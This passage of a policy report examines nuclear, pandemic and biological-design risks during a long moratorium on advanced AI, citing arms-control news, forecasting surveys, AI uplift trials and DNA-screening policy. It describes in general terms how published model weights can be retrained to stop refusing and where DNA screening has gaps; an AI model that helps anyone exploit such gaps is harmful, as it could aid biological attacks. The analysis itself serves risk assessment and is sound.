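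New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty was already weak because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Putin offered to keep the limits for another year. Trump, who wants a treaty that includes China, ignored the offer, but the two countries agreed to reopen a high-level military channel closed since 2021.

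Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the leaders set no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals. Five nuclear powers made the same statement in January 2022, and their own dialogue has produced no measurable arms control since 2010, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*.

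The wider treaties are in trouble too. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. If countries without nuclear weapons lose faith in that bargain, they will have plenty of time to build them during a forty-year delay.

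The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Governments have mostly behaved as if it applied. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past 30 years. That restraint may not last, as the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The United States also accuses China of testing in secret, which China denies. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's arms control chief, thinks the suspected tests justify preparing to test on an "equal basis".

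Better detection might settle such accusations before anyone acts on them. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect hidden nuclear tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States is also pressing China to agree that each country can visit the other's nuclear sites.

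### How a nuclear war could become existential

Blast, fire and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity lives far from any likely target. The larger danger is hunger. If enough soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

Lili Xia and colleagues published the main study of famine after nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They estimated how much soot each of six hypothetical wars would send into the stratosphere, then used a climate model to calculate the resulting cold and darkness. From the effects on crops and fisheries, they calculated how many people each country could still feed if international trade stopped and governments distributed food efficiently.

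| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last scenario is close to a worst case. It involves more warheads than the 4,012 that SIPRI counts as deployed worldwide, and many of those deployed warheads would hit missile silos and bases rather than cities. However, both countries have more warheads in storage and can now deploy them without breaking a treaty.

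The model depends most on its first step, the soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire from a single 15-kiloton bomb and applied the result to a war with 100 such bombs, similar to the smallest war in the table. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, and they thought significant global cooling was very unlikely. The two teams therefore disagree about whether nearly the same war would starve a quarter of a billion people or almost nobody outside the countries that fought it.

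Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics objected that Reisner's team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. Reisner's team replied that adding fuel did not change their conclusion. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got both results from one set of models. With little fuel the soot stayed low, but with dense fuel it rose and cooled the planet for several years. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the lower stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it about ten kilometres higher. This supports the claim that soot keeps rising once it gets high enough, but it doesn't show how much soot from a burning city would get that high.

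The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the question for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Their committee traced the effects from the choice of targets through fires, soot and climate to crops and society. It found large uncertainties along the way and did not choose between the competing views. It recommended that research teams run their models on the same scenarios and that better data be gathered on the flammable material in modern cities.

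Doubts about soot lower the expected death toll, but it is still large. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman thinks severe cooling is less likely, expects the two sides to use fewer warheads, and has more faith in emergency food measures, but he still expects billions of deaths.

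Even in the worst war in the table, about a billion people would survive, many of them in places such as Australia that no missile hit and that grow far more food than their people eat. The war would be existential only if the survivors later died out or never rebuilt. They might lose too many engineers and factories, fight over what was left, or find that the easily reached oil and coal were already used up. But they would have libraries, seeds and plenty of scrap metal. Nobody has good evidence on how likely recovery would be. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major cause of disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament over whether nuclear war could end humanity.

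### The chance of a war within forty years

The largest survey on this question is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

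The next table extends the forecasts to forty years, assuming that they cover twenty years and that the hazard rate is constant. The last column also assumes that governments adopt all six policies in the survey at the start.

| Group | Before 2045 | Per year | Over 40 years | Over 40 years with six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 percent | 0.26 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Superforecasters | 1 percent | 0.05 percent | 2 percent | 1.2 percent |
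| US public | 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 19 percent | – |

Most other estimates are closer to the experts'. Rodriguez averaged several forecasts and got a 0.38 percent chance per year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or 14 percent over forty years. But experts may have overestimated the risk before. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, though that may have been luck.

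A war that kills 10 million people is very unlikely to be existential. Ord's figures imply that one in fifty full-scale nuclear wars would be. If the same proportion held for wars that kill 10 million people, the experts' 10 percent forecast of such a war would mean a 0.2 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the delay. The tournament's direct forecasts of extinction come to about 0.3 percent over forty years for experts and 0.04 percent for superforecasters. The main reason to prevent nuclear war during a delay is therefore the number of people it would kill, rather than the risk of existential catastrophe.

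Much of the danger comes from a few possible conflicts. The median expert gave China a 25 percent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5 to 10 percent. These answers imply that half of the total risk lies in futures where China invades. If the invasion itself would cause the added risk, preventing it would lower the total to about 3.3 percent. That is a bigger reduction than the experts expected from any single policy in the survey, though medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

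### What delaying AI does to the nuclear danger

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines provide most of that assurance because they are hard to find. A superintelligence might find them, or break into the systems that carry launch orders. A government that expected a rival to have a superintelligence soon might therefore be tempted to strike first. A delay removes this reason to strike for as long as governments trust it to last.

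A delay may reduce the risk of nuclear war less than it seems. When Williams and colleagues asked experts what would happen if missile submarines became easier to detect, the median forecast did not change, though some respondents may have been thinking of modest improvements in sonar rather than a sudden ability to find every submarine. If fear of future AI accounted for a fifth of the experts' risk estimate, a figure invented for illustration, removing it would lower the forty-year risk from about 10 to 8 percent. That is less than half the reduction the experts expected from the six policies. Sensors, underwater drones and missile defences would also keep improving during a delay, even without new AI.

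Armed forces would keep the AI they already have, which can sort satellite images, summarise intelligence and suggest targets, and they would find more uses for it over forty years. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but Portal Obronny notes that China made no commitment about AI in systems connected with the use of nuclear weapons. Human involvement is also a weak safeguard if an officer has ten minutes to decide and no way to check what the software shows. A moratorium on training would not restrict how armed forces use existing AI, so that needs a separate agreement.

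Delaying AI also means going without any help it would have given. A more capable system might find a way to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, a problem that has held back arms control for decades. It might also design missile defences good enough to frighten a rival into attacking. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. During a delay, existing models can still help inspectors compare satellite photographs.

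### Crisis communication

The experts and superforecasters in the survey liked the same two policies best. One was a secure network, hardened against physical damage and cyberattack, that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to each other in a crisis. Experts thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, and superforecasters thought 15 percent. The other was "failsafe reviews", in which each state would look for ways its own weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. Experts thought these would cut the risk by 20 percent, and superforecasters thought 10 percent.

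Experts gave the network and the reviews each a 15 percent chance of happening, which they thought $500 million of funding would raise to 25 percent for the network and 30 percent for the reviews. As a rough calculation, if the network would cut a 5 percent risk by 25 percent, making it 10 percentage points more likely lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points. Counting only the minimum of 10 million deaths, that saves 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each.

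| Policy | Cost per life, experts' figures | Cost per life, superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | $40,000 | $420,000 |
| Failsafe reviews | $33,000 | $1.7 million |

US agencies commonly consider a safety rule worthwhile even if it costs more than $10 million per life saved, and both policies meet that standard even on the superforecasters' figures. The network looks like the safer purchase because the two groups disagree less about it.

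Communication links also last. The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963 and has outlasted most of the treaties signed since. China has far fewer such arrangements. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests that Beijing set up a round-the-clock centre like those the Americans and Russians already run. The Americans used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia. ECFR also proposes that all three countries warn each other before launching certain missiles. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it gave the United States notice of submarine missile tests in 2024 and 2026. At the Shenzhen summit, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, Xi called for open channels and ways to manage crises. This makes a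 crisis centre easier to ask for than a cap on warheads. The median respondent to the survey did not think summits between adversaries changed the risk at all, which suggests diplomats should ask for something permanent.

### Launch policy

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Both countries keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their own missiles before the incoming ones land. That leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide, based on data from sensors that have been wrong before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

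Another forty years of high alert would increase the chance that a false alarm coincides with a crisis. Governments could remove warheads from missiles or make the missiles slower to fire in other ways. Critics worry that countries would race to reverse these steps, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to attack. A simpler change is to keep the missiles ready but rule out launching them on warning alone. A country with submarines at sea can wait, since enough of them would survive to retaliate. An AI delay helps directly here, because the longer submarines stay hidden, the less reason anyone has to fire early.

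A president could adopt such a policy without a treaty and without waiting for a rival. But the next president could quickly reverse it, and other countries could not verify that it was being followed. Over several decades, the policy would also need changes in equipment and training that take longer to undo.

### Limits on arsenals

Crisis lines make nuclear war less likely, and smaller arsenals also make it less deadly. In Xia's model, a war fought with 4,400 larger weapons leaves more than five billion people without food, compared with hundreds of millions for a war fought with 100 small ones. Even if Reisner's team is right about soot, fewer weapons would still burn fewer cities.

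But limits are slow to negotiate and have to be renewed. New START lasted fifteen years, so a forty-year delay would need two or three treaties like it in succession. China also has a strategic reason, beyond bargaining, to resist limits. Portal Obronny explains that China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its fairly small force has to survive an attack to deter one, and secrecy protects it. Any inspection that shows where the missiles are makes them easier to destroy.

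A planner could therefore start with limits that require countries to reveal little. ECFR suggests that all three countries voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to exceed even if it fills every silo. Nobody would verify this formally, but satellites can count silos and bombers well enough to expose a large breach. Keeping the informal halt on nuclear tests would also be useful, because it makes new warhead designs harder to trust and seismometers can detect all but small or well-hidden explosions. A long AI delay might also gradually make China more open, if its generals stopped expecting a rival's AI to turn inspection data into a target list.

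### Food after a war

A country can prepare to feed survivors without its rivals' agreement. These preparations would still be useful if the treaty on AI collapsed, and they would also help after a large volcanic eruption, which could cause the same kind of famine.

Storing enough food for everyone is not realistic. The world holds roughly 900 million tonnes of grain in stock. At about 0.6 kilograms per adult per day, this would feed eight billion people for six months if countries shared it, but harvests might be poor for years. Five years of grain would cost more than $2 trillion, excluding storage, and buying it quickly would make bread unaffordable for poor people now.

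Existing stocks could, however, cover the months needed to start producing other food. Farmers could stop feeding grain to animals, which now eat about a third of it, and plant crops that tolerate cold. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters study foods that need little sunlight, including seaweed, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that grow on natural gas. Most of these foods have never been produced at close to the scale a famine would require. A sensible programme for the first ten years of a delay would build a few pilot factories, write down how to copy them, and store seed for hardy crops. The best places for the factories are countries that would probably escape attack, because production needs electricity and spare parts that the warring countries may no longer have.

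Governments can justify prevention and food supply to voters by the lives they would save. Shulman and Thornley distinguish these from refuges, which are stocked shelters meant to help civilisation recover after almost everyone has died. Refuges do little for most people alive today, so governments should build them only as far as the public is willing to pay for the sake of later generations. Their cost would be modest and they address the existential part of nuclear risk, but they need crews, repairs and fresh supplies for the whole forty years, long after the politicians who paid for them have left office.

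## Preparing for pandemics when existing AI stays in use

A pandemic could start in any of thousands of laboratories, whereas preventing a nuclear war means influencing nine governments. By the time a treaty stopped developers from training larger AI models, millions of people would already be using models with extensive virology knowledge. The treaty would keep those models at roughly the same level, but people would have decades to learn what else the models can do.

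### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and tighten its rules later. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad.

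These safeguards fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it offline, where no company sees the requests, and can train it further until it stops refusing them. The developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Published models are also nearly as good as the best private ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that published models are four months behind the best private ones. That estimate concerns general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. But after a halt in 2027, the public would probably have free copies of models close to the best of late 2026.

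Developers often justify a release by comparing it with what is already public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model gives novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, the total danger can keep growing in small steps. A moratorium would stop this only if it barred companies from publishing the closed models they already had. Otherwise the best private model of 2027 could become public in 2035, perhaps because its owner went bankrupt or somebody stole it.

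### What general-purpose models add

Researchers call the extra ability AI gives a would-be attacker "uplift". Anthropic divides the danger into two levels. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treats both models as CB-1 but not CB-2. The company calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources. Anthropic later put Opus 5 at CB-1 too.

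OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" biological risk since July 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic both judge their own products, and outsiders have questioned how well they do it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more tests with human participants, and let others assess the risk independently.

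The models do extremely well on written tests. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026 and found that the model outscored every human expert on questions about biology and biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices in which those with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

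Laboratory work has been harder for AI to improve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with biological safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model how a scientist rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

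Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. So the result is weak evidence about whether a novice could carry out a whole attack, with or without AI.

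The trial's relevance to a long delay depends heavily on why the models failed to help. If the obstacle is manual skill that people learn only by practice, it may persist for decades. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits that explanation. But Homeland Security Newswire describes an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and a moratorium starting in 2027 would leave in use models at least a year and a half newer than those in the trial.

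By November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection was still in the early stages of one, and the trial it had completed asked participants only for written plans. The other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), experts judged the work of 527 teams without knowing which had used AI. Overall, AI's help stayed below the study's danger threshold, and biological weapons caused less concern than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

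People would also get better at using the models they had. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a virology test on which novices with AI scored 28 percent, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Part of that gap exists because the novices used older models. The rest suggests that novices miss much of the help models can give, and forty years of practice and better software could let them use more of it without any new model.

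### From test scores to epidemics

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance. The table extends the experts' medians to forty years, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

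| Condition | Chance per year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 percent | 11 percent |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5 percent | 45 percent |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25 percent | 40 percent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4 percent | 15 percent |

AI had met the second condition by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now 1.5 percent a year, but a later survey suggests that forecasters do not believe this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, and their median estimate was again 0.3 percent a year. After the forecasters learned that AI had not helped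 novices in Hong's trial, the median fell to 0.2 percent a year, or 8 percent over forty years.

Those forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If a repeat found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 percent a year. A new trial would therefore be far more useful to planners than another written test, and it should come before governments decide which models may stay in use.

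The drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent in the first survey depends on safeguards that a late moratorium could not fully provide. The experts assumed that the law would keep the most capable models closed, that companies would stop users from bypassing refusals, and that DNA suppliers would check customers and orders. A law cannot close a model whose weights are already public, so if an open model reached the dangerous level before the halt, reducing the risk would depend much more on DNA screening.

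GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers for attacks by one person. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. All these estimates are based on little evidence because such attacks are so rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim says they are rare because few people want to commit terrorism. That is reassuring for any one year, but a forty-year delay gives those few much more time to acquire the skill.

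### Dangers that would grow without better AI

Biology would keep advancing even if every AI model stayed as it was. A letter of synthetic DNA cost several dollars around 2000 and now costs less than ten cents. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026) reports that scientists can now assemble complete viral and bacterial genomes, and that some laboratories print DNA on their own benchtop machines instead of ordering it. The same trend makes medical research cheaper, so few governments would want to reverse it.

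A pandemic could also start by accident, without an attacker. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a photographer who worked upstairs. After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus at work. The total risk rises with the number of laboratories and the danger of what they make, and both could increase during a long delay in advanced AI. In July 2026 the United States adopted a new policy on high-risk life sciences research. The head of the National Institutes of Health says in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous experiments that give pathogens new abilities.

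Governments could also build biological weapons. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, which both countries deny. A state can hire experienced virologists, so a chatbot adds less to its abilities than to a novice's. A state can also keep a programme going for decades, as the Soviet Union did.

Mirror bacteria would be a new kind of danger. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. The proteins in every known organism, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, warned against building one. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules,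 so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might not be able to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria might not find enough food, since many nutrients also have a handedness. But some nutrients do not, and ordinary bacteria can already live on those. Adamala and her colleagues thought building such an organism was at least a decade away, even with a large effort. Mirror bacteria therefore matter in a plan that runs to 2067, although someone who expects superintelligence in 2032 can almost ignore them. People in remote places might survive a nuclear war, but they couldn't rely on surviving mirror bacteria, which could eventually reach them too.

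Preventing mirror life seems to require unusually few sacrifices. A ban on making living mirror cells would do little harm to medicine, because chemists can make mirror-image drugs without them. The best time to agree on a ban is before any company or army has invested in the technology.

### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to build a virus would need to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. American companies began making these checks voluntarily after researchers built poliovirus from its chemical components in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

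On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

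The policy does not cover private laboratories and companies, and a future president could revise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to test the screening systems with no guarantee of extra money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Wang quotes, worries about DNA orders shorter than the 50-letter limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that older benchtop machines are still in use and that scientists can alter pathogens without buying long pieces of DNA.

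Congress could close the largest gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA companies signed a letter in June calling for such a law. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

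Screening is quick to build but may not stay effective for forty years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds this effort, but acknowledge that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. AI can help disguise a dangerous sequence, and new techniques make it easier to assemble genomes from short pieces. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Screening could provide protection for the first ten or fifteen years of a delay while governments build defences that do not depend on detecting dangerous buyers.

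### Finding and containing an outbreak

Ordinary tests look for diseases that doctors already suspect. Sequencing machines can instead read all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, and software can look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If infections double every four days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 100, gives about 27 days' more warning. It would be even more useful against a virus that spread for months before making anyone ill.

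Some countries already sequence samples from airports and sewage. A national network of this kind could be running within two to five years and would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Sequencing gets cheaper with time, so the same budget would buy earlier warning in 2050 than in 2030. But a warning helps only if officials act on it and people can protect themselves.

Respirators are the quickest protection to buy. These close-fitting masks filter out at least 94 or 95 percent of fine particles, and they work against any airborne pathogen, even one that hasn't been identified. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks needed for a severe pandemic. Reusable rubber respirators cost roughly $30 each, so a government could equip 50 million essential workers in a year or two for about $1.5 billion, plus spare filters. There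 is strong laboratory evidence that good respirators block particles, but workplace trials give less consistent results, partly because people wear them badly or take them off.

Cleaner indoor air protects people even when they aren't wearing masks. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air. One form of ultraviolet, far-UVC, appears safe around people at suitable doses. In a study published in 2022, far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98 percent within minutes in a room-sized test chamber at the University of Leeds in England. But an Australian trial of ultraviolet lamps in care homes, published in 2025, found at most a small reduction in respiratory infections. Residents also catch infections in rooms without lamps, so the trial does not show what would happen if most buildings had clean air.

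A portable filter for a classroom costs about $300, so a million of them would cost about $300 million, plus electricity and replacement filters. Installing better ventilation systems in most buildings would cost far more and take perhaps twenty years, because owners normally replace ventilation equipment only when it wears out. In 2023, an American engineering society published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but it is binding only where a law or contract adopts it.

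Together, these measures can stop an epidemic even if none is enough alone. If each infected person would normally infect three others and cleaner air halves that number to 1.5, the epidemic still grows. If respirators halve it again, to 0.75, the outbreak dies out. Both measures also save lives in an ordinary winter, so voters benefit from the spending even if no attack comes.

Vaccines give longer protection but depend on knowing the pathogen. In 2020, regulators first authorised a fully tested covid vaccine about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. That requires prototype vaccines for each of the roughly 25 families of virus that infect people, as well as factories that stay in working order between pandemics. Such a programme would cost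 billions of dollars and take ten years or more. Governments can also set this work back, as the US health department did in August 2025 when it cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that manufacturers can redesign fastest.

Existing AI can help prepare for pandemics, and a moratorium need not stop this. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Its aims include speeding up vaccine discovery and preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

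### Which defences a long delay favours

A defence that takes many years to build gains most from a longer horizon. Suppose a country improves its indoor air at a steady pace over twenty years. After five years, a quarter of its buildings are finished, and people have had the equivalent of about seven months of full protection. After forty years, they have had the equivalent of thirty years. The full programme costs four times as much as the first five years of work, so each dollar of installation buys twelve times as much protection over forty years as over five. Respirators give nearly full protection within a year or two, and the stock needs replacing periodically, so their value per dollar barely depends on the horizon.

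| Defence | Time to build | If AI ends other risks in 5 years | If AI is delayed for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 1 to 4 years | Worth doing now | Worth doing, but may weaken |
| Respirators | 1 to 2 years | Worth doing now | Worth doing, with regular replacement |
| Detection by sequencing | 2 to 5 years | Some value | High value, and cheaper over time |
| Cleaner air in most buildings | About 20 years | Little beyond the busiest places | Very high value |
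| Vaccines for every virus family | 10 years or more | Little, apart from early results | Very high value |
| Ban on mirror bacteria | A few years | Little | Very high value at low cost |

Someone who thinks a short delay and a long one are equally likely should start with screening and respirators, which are useful either way, and then fund slower projects that also bring early benefits. Better air in hospitals and schools reduces ordinary flu within a year. A vaccine for one virus family is useful before vaccines for the other 24 are ready. A ban on mirror bacteria has no early benefit, but it imposes so little burden that even a modest chance of a long delay justifies it.

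The slow projects also have to last through decades without a pandemic. A health minister can save money by letting masks expire or closing an idle vaccine factory, and voters may not notice until the next pandemic. Clean air is harder to cut once building codes require it, because owners replace old equipment with equipment that meets the code. Governments that have a few years of public concern after a pandemic should therefore use some of that time to change building codes, rather than putting everything into stockpiles that later budgets have to renew.

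## Deciding which biological and other narrow AI a moratorium covers

A vaccine designer and someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may use the same software. Much of this software is narrow AI, meaning AI built for one field or task. A treaty against superintelligence could ban it, restrict it or leave it alone. The choice matters more in a long delay, because narrow AI could keep improving for decades while general-purpose models did not.

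### What biological design tools do

Biological design tools are narrow AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, can often predict it from the order of the amino acids in minutes. A vaccine designer can use the predicted shape to see where antibodies could reach a virus.

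Protein-design tools work in the other direction. A researcher picks a target, such as a patch on the surface of a tumour cell, and the tool proposes a new protein that should attach to it. In May, Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released models that design such proteins, and it reports that the proteins work in laboratory experiments (Biohub, 2026).

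*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a genome model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. A mutation that makes a sequence far less probable according to the model is probably harmful. Doctors might use this to judge whether an unfamiliar change in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is dangerous.

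Evo 2 can also write DNA. Given the start of a very small bacterium's genome, it produced sequences about 600,000 letters long. Nearly 70 percent of their genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18 percent for the previous version. The team checked these sequences with software rather than in living cells. Researchers have since used Evo models to design a working virus, with a much smaller genome, that infects only bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year, describes this 11-gene design as a proof of concept and raises the hope that later ones could treat bacterial infections.

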